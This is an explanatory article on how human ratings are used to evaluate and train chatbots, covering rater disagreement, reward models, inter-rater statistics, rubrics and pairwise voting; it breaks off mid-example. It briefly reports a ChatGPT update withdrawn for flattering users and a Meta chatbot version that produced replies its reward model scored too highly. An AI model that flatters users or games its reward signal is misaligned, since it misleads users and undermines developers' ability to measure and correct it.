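# Human Feedback for Judging Chatbot Conversations When Quality Is Hard to Define

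## Why a good conversation is hard to define, and how ratings shape a chatbot

In chatbot development, human feedback means people's judgements of a system's replies, such as a paid rater's score, a vote between two answers or a thumbs-up from a user. Developers use these judgements to compare versions of a chatbot, train new ones and choose which to release. They depend on people because nobody has a complete written definition of a good conversation. A program can check a sum or run code, but it is much harder to establish whether a reply was tactful, the right length or what the person actually needed.

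### One question, two defensible replies

A dataset drawn mostly from real user requests includes this message: "Is a gold or silver necklace better for a gift?" One 356-word reply gives a numbered list of factors to consider, and the other, at 53 words, says the choice comes down to personal preference. Someone standing at a shop counter probably wants the short reply, while someone with a week to go and no ideas can use the list. If the user mentioned earlier that the recipient only wears silver, both replies are bad. A reply's quality also depends on what happens afterwards. The short reply might prompt the user to describe the recipient and get a proper recommendation, but a rater who sees only that reply can't know whether it did.

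The necklace question comes from *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024), which examined two large collections of paired replies, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, in which several raters had judged each pair. Raters disagreed about which reply was better in 39% of the MultiPref pairs and 24% of the HelpSteer2 pairs, not counting ties and cases where everyone's preference was slight. The researchers then sorted a sample of the disagreements by cause, often finding more than one per case. Length played a part in 38% of the sampled disagreements in one dataset and 44% in the other, and mistakes in the replies played a part in 14% and 24%, respectively. Most of the disagreement therefore came from taste or vague requests, and rather little from careless rating.

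Part of the difficulty is that queries leave out information. In *Contextualized Evaluations*, Malaviya, Chang and colleagues (2024) sampled 3,580 queries from five chatbot test datasets and had a language model classify them. About 76% were open-ended, meaning that many different detailed answers would be acceptable. Their example is "Is coffee good for you?", where an answer praising antioxidants would be wrong for someone with certain health conditions. They added invented background to such queries, such as the user having hypertension, and showed it to both the chatbots and the raters. The share of human judgements that matched the majority rose from 66–71% to 74–76%, depending on which two chatbots were compared, but the rise was statistically significant for only one of the three pairs.

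The same change reversed a ranking. Without background, human raters favoured Google's Gemini-1.5-Flash over OpenAI's GPT-4o by 49% to 40%; with it, they favoured GPT-4o by 53% to 33%. But when only the raters had the background, Gemini still led. The reversal therefore came mostly from the chatbots writing different replies, and less from raters judging the original replies differently. Even when raters had the background, about a quarter of individual judgements went against the majority.

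The remaining disagreement seems to reflect real differences between people. In *GrowLoop*, Lin, Gao and colleagues (2026) at Amap, Alibaba's mapping company, had a fixed panel of experts rate how human-like a chatbot's replies were. The panel was unanimous on only about half. One kind of rater found a brief reply cold, while another found it suitably restrained. Lin and colleagues regard such judgments as tacit knowledge, which people apply easily but cannot fully explain, and they hold that neither rater is wrong. They add that expectations rise as chatbots improve, so any written standard would become outdated.

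### Why counting shared words failed

Researchers once hoped to avoid all this with a formula. Machine translation had a successful one, BLEU, which counts how many short word sequences in the system's output also occur in a human reference translation. It does this for single words, pairs, triples and runs of four, takes the geometric mean of the results, and penalizes output that is too short. A geometric mean is zero if any of its terms is zero, so an output that shares no run of four words with the reference scores zero unless someone adds a small correction.

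That is tolerable for translation, since two good translations of a sentence tend to share a lot of wording, but two good replies in a conversation may share none. *How NOT To Evaluate Your Dialogue System* (Liu, Lowe and colleagues, 2016) gives an example in which a friend suggests going to see a movie. The reference reply turns the idea down and asks for something active. A reply that accepts and mentions a new film about Turing is also sensible, but its BLEU score is 0.

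Twenty-five volunteers from a computer science department used a scale of 1 to 5 to rate 100 replies from Twitter chat and 100 from technical help conversations about the Ubuntu operating system. On Twitter, the best word-overlap score had a rank correlation of 0.36 with the human ratings. On Ubuntu, no automatic score correlated significantly with them. The ratings from two random halves of the volunteers correlated at about 0.95, so the volunteers largely agreed on which replies were better, and the automatic scores captured little of that agreement.

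A hundred replies is a small test, but later studies found worse results. *Towards an Automatic Turing Test* (2017) reported even lower correlations, but much better ones for ADEM, a metric that learned from human ratings instead of counting words. *Achieving Reliable Human Assessment of Open-Domain Dialogue Systems* (2022) found correlations between −0.71 and −0.88 for three overlap scores, meaning that people tended to give lower ratings to chatbots whose wording matched the reference more closely.

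That left human judgement as the standard, more or less by default. Finch and Choi (2020), in *Towards Unified Dialogue System Evaluation*, surveyed 20 recent papers on open-ended chatbots and found that 14 still reported BLEU but 18 had people judge the output. There was little agreement about what to ask those people. The papers used 21 differently named qualities, and 11 of the names appeared in only one paper. Even the same name could mean different things. Chen (2021), in *Evaluation Metrics for Open-Domain Chatbots*, lists studies in which "engagingness" meant how much the rater had enjoyed the conversation, and another in which it meant whether the rater wanted to continue. Chen also describes an experiment in which five researchers scored replies for overall quality and for several specific qualities. The overall scores depended most on interest for two researchers, naturalness for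 two others and use of knowledge for the fifth.

### The feedback loop

These judgements do more than grade a finished product. They go back into it. The fullest public account comes from Meta, where Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, describe 15 successive versions of the model behind the AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Each round went roughly like this:

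1. **Collect conversations.** The team logged chats from live users and from internal testers, filtered them for privacy and safety, and sampled them so that no single popular character made up more than 3%.
2. **Obtain judgements.** Raters read a conversation, or held one themselves, and chose the more engaging of two replies. They also flagged faults such as needless refusals, and rewrote some bad replies.
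3. **Turn the judgements into scores.** The team trained a reward model, which learns to predict human judgements and can then score any reply, including the millions that no rater will ever see.
4. **Change the chatbot.** Training made high-scoring replies more likely. One method was to generate several replies to the same message, keep the one with the best score and have the chatbot imitate it; another was reinforcement learning, where the score acts directly as the reward.
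5. **Test and release.** The team ran an A/B test, an experiment that randomly assigns live users to different versions and compares the results. Typically 10% of traffic got the new version and 10% the old one, for a week.
6. **Collect again.** Users now talk to the new version, and those conversations are the raw material for the next round.

Step 3 usually uses the Bradley-Terry model, in which each reply gets a number r, and the predicted chance that a person prefers reply A to reply B is 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)). Equal numbers give 50%, a gap of one point gives 73%, and a gap of two gives 88%. Training adjusts the numbers until the predictions fit the raters' choices.

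People do more than rate conversations. Staff write the instructions for raters, users generate the conversations and take part in the A/B tests through ordinary use, and somebody decides whether to release the model. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), written after the company withdrew an update that flattered users, describes a similar arrangement for ChatGPT. Several reward signals, including whether users like a reply, shape the model in training. Experienced staff then chat with each candidate model to get a feel for it, and a small share of users try it while the company tracks their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage.

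An error in the judgements spreads because the reward model applies it everywhere. For example, *On Overcoming Miscalibrated Conversational Priors in LLM-based Chatbots* (2024) points out that raters usually judge one reply at a time, and that an attempted answer, even a wrong or wordy one, may look more helpful than a clarifying question. Training on such ratings undervalues these questions. We can fairly safely infer that the new version will ask fewer of them, so the next batch will contain fewer conversations in which a question helped, and raters will have fewer chances to correct the mistake.

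Something similar happens when raters' tastes differ. Zhang and colleagues found that reward models favoured one reply about as strongly on pairs that had split the raters as on pairs where the raters agreed, even when training included every rater's label instead of the majority's. A chatbot trained on those scores will learn one style of answer to the necklace question, which will serve people who prefer the other style less well.

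With the twelfth version of Meta's chatbot, an error reached users. On prompts from user traffic, the reward model preferred version 12 to its predecessor 70.7% of the time, compared with 50–65% for successful versions. In the A/B test, though, use per active user fell by 2.9% and the share of people using the characters barely changed. A second reward model, trained on internal testers' chats, gave version 12 a win rate of only 43.7%. Nie and colleagues concluded that training had led the chatbot to produce responses that the first reward model could not score reliably. They changed the raters' guidelines and the mix of data, and now treat any win rate above 65% as a warning.

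They also link the failure to a jump in emoji use. That explanation seems incomplete, since version 11 had the same jump and gained 18.2% in use per active user. The team caught the error only because it had a measurement from outside the reward model. An A/B test on usage can catch mistakes that drive people away, but it would miss a mistake that people enjoy.

Scores learned from ratings also become less accurate over time. A Meta reward model trained on ratings up to September 2024 picked the raters' choice 61% of the time on that month's live rating sessions, but only 50% to 51% of the time on the next three batches, about the same as chance. The conversations had changed, partly because the chatbot had changed.

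### Reliability, validity and kappa

A judgement can be unreliable, invalid or both. It is reliable if it comes out the same when repeated, either by the same person on another day or by a different person. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) takes the first form, known as test-retest reliability, from the social sciences. Validity means that the score measures quality rather than something else, and *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) treats this as the basic test of any measuring system. BLEU is perfectly reliable because it gives the same score every time it is run on the same text, but it is nearly worthless for judging open conversation.

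Validity is the harder of the two to check, because there is no answer key. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, borrow a procedure from researchers who measure concepts like democracy or ideology. These researchers first write down which meaning of the concept they intend and debate that choice. They then build the instrument (the instructions, the scale and the way ratings are combined) and debate separately whether it fits the definition. To judge the fit, they can check whether the score covers the whole concept, moves with other measures of it and predicts what it should. Wallach, Desai and colleagues also insist that a measure valid in one setting be checked again in the next. This is demanding for chatbots, because each round of the feedback loop changes the setting.

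Reliability at least has a standard statistic. Suppose two raters each label the same 100 conversations as good or bad:

| | Rater B: good | Rater B: bad | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Rater A: good** | 60 | 15 | 75 |
| **Rater A: bad** | 10 | 15 | 25 |
| **Total** | 70 | 30 | 100 |

They agree on 60 + 15 = 75 conversations, so raw agreement is 0.75. That sounds decent, but both raters say "good" most of the time and would often coincide by luck. If each handed out labels at random in these same proportions, both would say "good" with probability 0.75 × 0.70 = 0.525 and both "bad" with probability 0.25 × 0.30 = 0.075. Chance agreement is therefore 0.60. Cohen's kappa is the part of the possible improvement over chance that the raters achieved:

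κ = (0.75 − 0.60) / (1 − 0.60) = 0.375

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would give. Krippendorff's alpha, a related statistic, also corrects for chance, but it is calculated from disagreement and works for larger groups of raters.

Real kappas are often no higher than the one in the invented example. Zhang and colleagues report 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2, using a version of kappa that penalises large disagreements more than small ones. The volunteers in the 2016 word-overlap study agreed more, with a median kappa of about 0.55, but one in five of the replies they saw was a random line from elsewhere in the data, which even people with different tastes can agree to rate poorly. Kappa also depends on how common bad conversations are. If the 75 agreements in the example had been split about evenly between "good" and "bad", chance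 agreement would have been 0.50 and kappa 0.50. When a chatbot rarely fails, kappa tends to be low even if the raters are careful.

When raters often disagree, noise in their labels can obscure real improvement in a reward model. When Nie and colleagues checked reward models against one randomly chosen rater's label per pair, training seemed to make almost no difference. The model that scores replies one at a time reached at best 60.2% accuracy, against 59.0% with no training. On pairs where three raters had agreed, the same kind of training raised accuracy from 66.8% to about 71%. Testing only on unanimous pairs reduces the noise but excludes the conversations people disagree about. Kappa doesn't distinguish a careless rater from one who just prefers shorter answers.

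Developers hold four main views on whose judgement to use. Some trust trained raters with written criteria, and others trust people who choose between two answers. A third group would rely on the people using the live system, and a fourth would give most of the work to model judges, which are language models that grade another model's output. They disagree about whether anyone can set the criteria before grading begins, whether users' approval reflects quality, how few human labels are enough, and which signal should take priority when they conflict.

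## The case for trained raters with written criteria

Supporters of trained raters want every judgement of a conversation to come with reasons that others can check. Their simplest argument is that users often can't tell what a reply has left out. *When Empathy Misses the Goal* (Ariel and Laban, 2026) describes someone who has just lost their job, is scared, has two months of savings and asks what to do first. A reply that tells them to take their time and lean on friends and family might well earn a thumbs-up. A rater who knows the American system would see that the reply never mentions filing for unemployment benefits that day, even though a claim takes two to three weeks to process. It also leaves out COBRA, which lets people keep an employer's health insurance for a while after leaving.

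Written criteria also make a verdict easier to dispute. With only a score of two out of five, the developer knows just that something went wrong. But if the rater marks the ninth reply as "ignores what the user just said", anyone can read that reply and disagree. *SAFE-Teen* (2026), a test of how chatbots handle teenagers' mental health, requires its grader, a language model, to cite the messages that show a rule applies and the ones that decided the score. Other teams can also apply written definitions to a different chatbot, or change any they think are wrong.

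### Turning "engaging" into something a rater can see

The method has to work for vague qualities too, and "engaging" is about as vague as they come. Finch and Choi define engaging replies as ones that are engaging to the user and fulfil the goals the user implies, which is partly circular. Liang and Li (2021), in *Towards Standard Criteria for human evaluation of Chatbots*, found that chatbot papers used the word for a willingness to continue the conversation. Suppose a team adopts that meaning. A rater can't see willingness in a transcript, so the team first lists behaviours that probably affect it. Finch, Finch and Choi (2022), in *Don't Forget Your ABC's*, offer a ready-made stock: in their method, ABC-Eval, raters mark whether each of 16 behaviours occurs in each reply. Three of those, with invented boundary examples, could look like this:

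| The reply... | Mark yes | Mark no |
|---|---|---|
| follows up on what the user just said | The user has taken up climbing; the reply asks whether it's indoors or outdoors | The reply is "That's great!" |
| ignores what the user just said | The user asks about a film; the reply asks about the weather | The reply admits to not knowing the film, then changes the subject |
| needlessly repeats earlier information | The reply recommends the same book for the second time | The reply repeats an address because the user asked for it again |

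The team then has to choose whether to rate each reply or the whole conversation. Rating each reply shows where a conversation went wrong, but repetition only appears over several turns, and a conversation can be dull even though every reply is fine. A single rating at the end covers the whole conversation but depends on the rater's memory. In *Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem* (Smith, Hsu and colleagues, 2022), people judged each of a chatbot's six replies and then the conversation as a whole. Their final ratings tended to follow their ratings of the later replies more closely than those of the early ones. For "engaging", the team might have raters mark the three behaviours on every reply and say once, at the end, whether they would want to carry on.

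Raters can mark the behaviours yes or no, but willingness comes in degrees, so they usually score it on a Likert scale, picking a point from, say, 1 to 5. One person's 4 may be another's 3, and some people avoid the ends of the scale. *Towards Best Experiment Design for Evaluating Dialogue System Output* (Santhanam and Shaikh, 2019) compared a six-point Likert scale with three alternatives. For each method, 40 crowdworkers (people who take small paid tasks online) judged replies in 50 Reddit conversations. The paper measured agreement with the intraclass correlation (ICC), which is 1 when raters give identical scores. For coherence, the ICC was 0.77 on the Likert scale, 0.80 when people ranked the replies from best to worst, and 0.92 when they scored each reply against a human one fixed at 100.

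The 0.92 agreement may overstate how well the method works. With the fixed reference, ratings of coherence and readability also correlated with each other at 0.79, against 0.1 on the Likert scale. Santhanam and Shaikh suspect that the number 100 anchored people's answers. If so, part of the extra agreement came from raters using the same starting point, and is little evidence that they judged well.

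Boundary examples come next, and they matter most where a definition sounds clearer than it is. For example, ABC-Eval has a label for antisocial replies. If a user says that a friend took them to the aquarium and the chatbot answers "Your friend sounds annoying," the label applies because the reply degrades someone the user cares about. It doesn't apply when a user says pizza is the best food and the chatbot answers "You're crazy," because that reply most likely expresses a difference of opinion. Finch and colleagues collected such cases from raters' mistakes in trial runs, then added them to practice conversations.

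Each rater marked three practice conversations per task. After each one, the software showed the rater every answer that differed from the researchers', with an explanation. The third conversation was the test, and for most tasks a rater passed if they made mistakes on no more than two turns.

Students agreed more when they had fewer labels to consider at once. In the first trial, they had to keep up to nine labels in mind, which they complained about, and Krippendorff's alpha was 0.18. Finch and colleagues then split the work into tasks of one to four labels, and alpha rose to 0.49. Some of that increase came from having more graduate students in the second trial, but among graduate students alone alpha still rose from 0.39 to 0.50. The evidence that training helped is much weaker. In a third trial with four undergraduates, alpha was 0.43 overall and 0.45 among those who had passed the training,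 a difference far too small to support any conclusion.

The last step is to check whether the behaviours are related to the quality the team started from. Finch and colleagues compared their labels with overall ratings from the students who had held the conversations. Labels for emotional understanding, relevance, consistency and commonsense mistakes predicted those ratings fairly well. Labels for accurate use of facts hardly predicted them, so a team that had assumed interesting facts make a conversation good would have learned from this check that they made little difference, at least with those chatbots.

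### Early experiments on reliability

By 2021 researchers had plenty of criteria and no common set. Liang and Li went through 105 chatbot papers from six conferences, published between 2016 and 2020, and found more than 27 different criteria. "Overall quality" was the most popular, with 40 papers. "Fluency" came second, but nearly half of the papers that used the word were really measuring grammar or naturalness. Liang and Li proposed five standard criteria:

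- **Readability:** the reply is easy to understand.
- **Relevance:** it connects with what came before.
- **Consistency:** it agrees with what is already known, including common sense.
- **Informativeness:** it adds new information.
- **Naturalness:** a human could plausibly have written it.

Liang and Li left out overall quality because it was too vague for workers to judge, and engagingness because nobody can judge it from a single reply, though they accepted that it suits tests with several turns. A year earlier, Finch and Choi had reduced their own list to eight criteria and kept both. The two attempts at a standard disagreed mainly because Liang and Li had single replies in mind.

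*Achieving Reliable Human Assessment of Open-Domain Dialogue Systems*, by Tianbo Ji and colleagues, provides the best early evidence that ratings can be repeatable. Crowdworkers chatted with a bot on a topic of their choice, sending at least ten messages. They then rated how much they agreed with seven statements, such as "The chatbot stays on topic," on a sliding scale from 0 to 100 labeled only at the ends.

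Two further devices made the scores usable. One was standardisation, which removes the effect of harsh and lenient raters:

z = (score − that rater's average) / that rater's standard deviation

When two raters score the same conversation, a 60 from a harsh rater can be stronger praise than a 90 from a lenient one. If the harsh rater averages 40 with a standard deviation of 10, the 60 has a z-score of 2, while the 90 has a z-score of only 1 if the lenient rater averages 75 with a standard deviation of 15.

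The other test used a deliberately broken bot that picked random replies and scrambled their meaning. Each worker held six conversations, one of them with this bot. Ji and colleagues threw out all ratings from any worker who didn't score it significantly lower than the others. This removed 31% of workers in the first run and 44% in the second. The test is clever because workers can pass it without agreeing with each other.

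They then repeated the whole experiment, and the overall scores of the ten chatbots correlated at 0.969 between the two runs. That is impressive, but some of the chatbots were much worse than others, which made it easier for a second crowd to rank them in nearly the same order. Agreement about individual conversations was lower. Among pairs of workers who had passed the trap, correlations most often fell between 0.6 and 0.7, and some of the remaining difference was legitimate because they had chosen different topics. The statement about whether the chatbot seemed robotic was also less repeatable than the rest, at 0.646. Because these workers had almost no training, the result supports written statements and careful filtering more than it supports trained raters.

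Smith and colleagues, at Facebook AI Research, had less encouraging results, finding no method that worked best in every comparison. They compared a chatbot called BlenderBot with three weaker versions of it, using five ways of collecting judgements from crowdworkers. A method did well if people using it picked BlenderBot by a wide margin. Against a version with no training on conversations, BlenderBot got 93% of wins when crowdworkers chose between two replies at every turn, and 71% when they rated whole conversations from 1 to 5. Against a much smaller version, the ratings did better, giving BlenderBot 60% of wins compared with 49% for the turn-by-turn choice. Against a version that wrote shorter replies, comparing two conversations side by side worked best.

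This measure of sensitivity is weak because it assumes that BlenderBot was better. In the comparison of reply lengths, a method that merely made people favor longer replies would also have looked sensitive.

They also found that when people chose between replies turn by turn, the win rates were much the same whether the question was which reply they preferred, which sounded more human or which was more interesting. Raters who judged one chatbot at a time and saw all the questions side by side did distinguish between the criteria, marking 70% of BlenderBot's replies as human-like but only 44% as interesting. Naming a criterion evidently doesn't guarantee that raters will apply it separately, and they may also need to see what it doesn't cover.

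Annotators agreed more on most of ABC-Eval's yes/no labels than on 1-to-5 ratings or side-by-side comparisons of broader qualities, because the labels describe narrower things. Finch and colleagues collected 400 conversations of about 30 turns each between students and four chatbots, and had experienced annotators from a commercial firm label them. A second annotator also labeled 100 of the conversations. Together, the labels explained more of the variation in the students' overall ratings than the broader ratings or comparisons did.

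The final set of behaviour labels took a median of 15.2 minutes per conversation, compared with 2.8 minutes for rating the whole conversation on eight qualities. At $20 an hour, that comes to about $2,000 for labelling all 400 conversations and $370 for rating them. People who could do the work were also hard to find, because too few students took part and few workers from Amazon's Mechanical Turk passed the training. Finch and colleagues recommended the cheaper whole-conversation rating for measuring overall quality, with behaviour labels added when developers want to know what is wrong.

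The ABC-Eval chatbots broke with common sense in 15–20% of their replies and ignored the user in about 10%, so raters could tell them apart with a general list of faults. Current models rarely fail so plainly, and raters using the same list would probably find little to mark. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Automated Dialogue Analysis* (2023) used ABC-Eval's human labels as an answer key to test whether language models could do the labelling.

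### Criteria for a single conversation

Newer tests often have separate criteria for each conversation. The best-known example is HealthBench, which OpenAI published in 2025. According to *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), 262 physicians across 60 countries helped to develop its 5,000 health conversations and wrote the criteria. Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points, so a reply can gain points for something useful or lose them for something harmful. For a message about a baby's fever, a physician might award points for asking the baby's age and deduct them for advice to wait a few days.

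The conversations fall into seven themes, and the criteria into five broad kinds. Developers can therefore see where a model fails, which a single approval figure would hide. For example, average scores doubled within a year, but worst-case performance was a third lower, and models were still unreliable in emergencies and when they needed to ask for more information.

A language model normally does the grading, but OpenAI also had physicians grade a large set of replies by hand, on 34 criteria that recur across conversations. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed the resulting 60,896 verdicts by 186 physicians. Each verdict records whether a reply met a criterion, and nearly every case had exactly two graders. The graders disagreed on 22.5% of cases. Physicians answered "met" 77% of the time, so two people answering at random in that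 proportion would disagree on about 35%. This gives a kappa of roughly 0.36, close to the invented example in the previous section.

Differences in strictness between physicians had little to do with their disagreement, accounting for 2.4% of the variation in verdicts. The choice of criterion accounted for 15.8%, mostly because some criteria are harder to meet. The remaining 81.8% depended on the particular case or on chance. When Borgohain and Mariathas looked at what predicted disagreement, the criterion explained less than 7%, so rewording the criteria would not reduce disagreement much.

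Physicians disagreed on 28.0% of cases where the conversation lacked context or the wording was ambiguous, compared with 13.2% where nothing was uncertain. Where the medicine itself was uncertain, they disagreed on 13.4%. So doctors seem able to agree on how a chatbot should handle an open medical question if they know enough about the patient. Malaviya and colleagues similarly found that raters agreed more when they had background about the user. Still, missing context and ambiguous wording explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, and most of the rest is unexplained. No physician graded the same case twice, so nobody knows how often the doctors would have disagreed with themselves.

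Teams also have to decide whose criteria go into the rubric. For *MedDialogRubrics* (2026), a test of medical consultations, three experts voted separately to keep or delete each proposed criterion and suggested changes to the wording. A criterion was kept if at least two experts voted for it. *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (2026) asked six experts whether they accepted its definitions. At least five accepted nearly every definition, but only four accepted those of "early signs" of risk in a user and of a chatbot "substituting professional care". The experts disagreed about where to draw the line before any of them had graded a reply, and the team revised the rubric in response.

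Ariel and Laban's published instructions to raters show how precise such a manual can be. To catch replies that are warm but unhelpful, like the one to the person who had lost their job, raters apply a deletion test. They mentally remove every sentence that only comforts or encourages. The reply scores 0 or 1 if the rest is still a complete reply, 2 if it is noticeably thin, and 3 if almost nothing remains. Separate scores cover how far the reply advances the user's goal and whether it recognises facts that rule out the obvious answer.

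Raters start with ten shared replies to calibrate, then work alone in batches of at most 20. They must justify extreme scores in writing and discuss any case where they differ by two points or more. Two outsiders who had no part in writing the rubric scored 191 replies. Their weighted kappas were 0.89 for the user's goal, 0.89 for the limiting facts and 0.79 for the deletion test, which are very high for judgements about conversation. However, some of that agreement comes from the scenarios, which are tidier than what real users write. Ariel and Laban wrote them all and redesigned any that lacked clear boundaries for raters.

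### Do raters judge what users care about?

A common objection is that raters are the wrong people to judge a conversation, because they are paid to read someone else's and need nothing from it themselves. Smith and colleagues argue that neither crowdworkers nor experts are necessarily a chatbot's intended audience.

In an Amazon competition for chatbots on its Alexa assistant, which Ji and colleagues describe, both Amazon employees and ordinary Alexa users rated conversations. The employees' scores were 20% lower on average, but the two sets of scores correlated at 0.93. If that correlation is accurate, experts are harsher than users but prefer much the same things. Ji and colleagues are wary of it because Amazon never published the data or said how many judgements it was based on. The chatbots were also from 2017, when bad ones were easy to spot.

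Supporters of trained raters can answer this objection. Raters can hold the conversation themselves, as Ji's crowdworkers did, and a team can test its criteria against the judgments of people who took part, as Finch and colleagues did. Supporters can also argue that raters are useful partly because they judge differently from participants. The person who had lost their job, for example, was in no position to notice the missing advice about unemployment benefit.

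A list of criteria will also leave things out. *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (2026) followed a team building a chatbot for education. The developers realised they couldn't write good criteria alone, so they brought in teaching experts. The experts reviewed the chatbot's replies alongside automatic scores, often disagreed with the scores, and refined the criteria. When they later talked to the chatbot, they asked for no major changes to the criteria but ran into several usability problems.

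That result supports the written criteria, but talking with the chatbot still revealed problems that reading transcripts had not. A sensible precaution is to keep an overall rating alongside the list, much as Finch and colleagues recommend. If a conversation meets every criterion and people still dislike it, the list is missing something. Supporters can then add it, although this raises the question of whether criteria can stay fixed while people grade.

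### When experts want different things

The evidence hardest to reconcile with this view comes from psychiatry. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three certified psychiatrists rated 360 chatbot replies to invented messages about problems such as self-harm, delusions and eating disorders. They had similar training, shared instructions and a calibrated rubric with eight factors for safety and quality, which is close to the ideal set-up for trained raters. Yet their agreement, measured by intraclass correlation (ICC), ranged from 0.087 to 0.295, below the usual minimum of 0.40. On one factor, Krippendorff's alpha was −0.203, meaning that they agreed less than chance would predict.

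The three psychiatrists disagreed most about suicide and self-harm, where one would hope for the clearest rules, and least about attention-deficit disorder. Low ICCs can also arise when all the replies are about equally good, but that can't be the whole explanation, because some of the psychiatrists were consistently harsher than others, by up to 1.69 points on a five-point scale. In interviews, each described a coherent approach. One put safety first, another cared most about keeping the person engaged, and the third gave more weight to cultural background. The first might therefore approve of a reply that urges someone to call a crisis line straight away, while the second might think it ends the conversation too soon.

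Three psychiatrists is a very small sample, and others might have agreed more. They also rated single replies without any patient history, and missing information of this sort was associated with disagreement in HealthBench. Supporters of written criteria would also argue that rating broad factors on a five-point scale makes disagreement more likely, and that small yes/no questions work better. *RubricsTree* (2026), a test for personal health assistants, offers some support from automated grading, where agreement with medical experts rose from a kappa of 0.431 to 0.787 when the criteria were split into small yes/no items.

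Narrow questions probably help, but partly because they avoid what people disagree about. Two people can agree that a reply gave a crisis line number and still disagree about whether it should have. Ariel and Laban score a reply against the user's stated goal. They acknowledge that some users may prefer a gentler, less practical answer, and they don't try to settle that question with their test.

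The clinicians in *SAFE-Teen* answered more specific questions than the psychiatrists did. They marked whether each criterion applied and, if it did, whether the chatbot had met, partly met or missed it. They still tended to judge differently from one another, and *SAFE-Teen* attributes this to different values, priorities and assumptions. The explanation is based on Jafari and colleagues' work, so it isn't really independent support.

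Lin and colleagues defend rubrics more modestly. They regard exact agreement as a meaningless target where experts are split, and claim only that working through a rubric brings out perspectives that would otherwise stay unspoken. Jafari and colleagues, who are more critical, reach a similar conclusion. They want developers to train on the disagreement itself instead of averaging expert scores, because averaging three clinical approaches may produce one that no clinician would follow. A developer could also choose one approach, write it into the rubric and say so openly. Raters would then agree more, but psychiatrists who favour the other approaches would think no better of the replies.

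## The case for choosing between two answers without stated criteria

Someone who asks two chatbots for a toast to a retiring colleague will usually know which draft they would rather deliver, but may find it much harder to say why. Supporters of pairwise comparison trust the choice more than the explanation. A choice can reflect anything the person noticed, including qualities that no rubric lists, and people can make it without first working out what makes a good toast.

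Choosing also removes differences in how people use a scale. A harsh rater and a lenient one can pick the same winner, so researchers don't need the z-scores that Ji and colleagues used. The three psychiatrists in the previous section disagreed partly because some of them scored everything lower. Comparing replies in pairs would remove that part of the disagreement, but not their different ideas of good care.

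Changing expectations also distort side-by-side comparisons less than they distort ratings. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) argues that people who judge chatbots have raised their standards over time. A reply that earned a 4 two years ago might get a 3 today, but when two replies are shown side by side, the same person judges both on the same day.

### From transcripts to public votes

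*ACUTE-EVAL* (Li, Weston and Roller, 2019) applies pairwise comparison to whole conversations. A crowdworker sees two transcripts side by side, with one speaker highlighted in each, and must choose one of the two speakers in answer to a question such as "Who would you prefer to talk to for a long conversation?" The question names a quality, so this isn't quite judging without criteria, but workers decide for themselves what the quality means.

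Even so, the wording may matter. Li and colleagues tried 13 questions on conversations where a human was clearly better than a weak chatbot. When they asked which speaker was more boring, 69.6% of workers gave the most common answer. When they asked workers to suppose that one speaker was interesting and the other boring, and to pick the interesting one, the figure was 86.7%. With about 20 answers per question, the gap is three or four people, so chance could explain much of it.

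In a later test with four chatbots and human speakers, forced choices showed significant differences in eight of the ten pairings, compared with six for Likert ratings. However, when Smith and colleagues compared five rating methods, none was consistently best. *Recipes for building an open-domain chatbot* (2020), which introduced BlenderBot, reused the forced-choice method and its questions.

Developers were also collecting choices between single replies to train reward models. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) reports that one well-known collection, from Anthropic, contains about 339,000 conversations but came from just 143 people. Chiang and colleagues built a website, also called Chatbot Arena, where anyone could judge. A visitor types any prompt and gets replies from two unnamed models. The visitor can send as many further messages as they like before voting for A,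 B, a tie or "both are bad", and learns the models' names only after voting. Chiang and colleagues chose comparisons because they doubted that so many people could apply one rubric consistently. Between April 2023 and January 2024, about 90,000 people cast 240,000 votes.

To check the votes, Chiang and colleagues had graduate students rejudge 160 battles for each of two pairs of models, looking up facts as they went. The students agreed with the original voters 73–83% of the time, and with each other 79–90% of the time. But GPT-4-Turbo was the stronger model in both pairs, and both voters and students preferred it in 76–89% of battles. Two people choosing independently at those rates would agree on roughly 67–75% of battles, ignoring ties, so the agreement between voters and students was modest at best after correcting for chance.

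Chiang and colleagues attribute most of the gap between voters and students to voters who made mistakes or overlooked factual errors. A leaderboard can still be accurate despite many random mistakes, because they average out over thousands of votes. But more votes won't correct the ranking if most voters miss the same kind of error.

### How votes become a ranking

The site ranks models with the Bradley-Terry formula, which the first section applied to single replies. Here each number R belongs to a whole chatbot, and the scale is the one familiar from chess ratings:

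P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(R_A − R_B)/400))

The formula predicts that a model with a 100-point lead will win 1 / (1 + 10^(−0.25)), or about 64%, of the time. Because the scores have to fit all the votes at once, a win over a strong model counts for more than a win over a weak one, and two models can be compared without being matched against each other. If A leads B by 100 points and B leads C by 100, then A leads C by 200, and the formula predicts that A would beat C about 76% of the time.

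*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) distinguishes between using the Bradley-Terry formula to rank chatbots on a leaderboard and using it to train a reward model. On a leaderboard, each chatbot is compared thousands of times, and the only goal is to estimate its score. In reward modeling, each reply is treated as a separate competitor and may appear in only one comparison, and the model also has to predict how replies that nobody compared would do. A leaderboard score therefore rests on much more direct evidence than a reward model's score for a new reply.

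The formula assumes that votes are independent. An enthusiast who votes 500 times for the same style of answer counts as 500 pieces of evidence, when one would be closer to the truth. It also assumes that all voters share one ranking, apart from random variation, and that assumption can fail even if every voter is perfectly consistent. Suppose A is a brief chatbot, B is a warm one and C is thorough, and three equally large groups of voters rank them like this:

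| Voters | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| People in a hurry | A | B | C |
| People who want company | B | C | A |
| People doing research | C | A | B |

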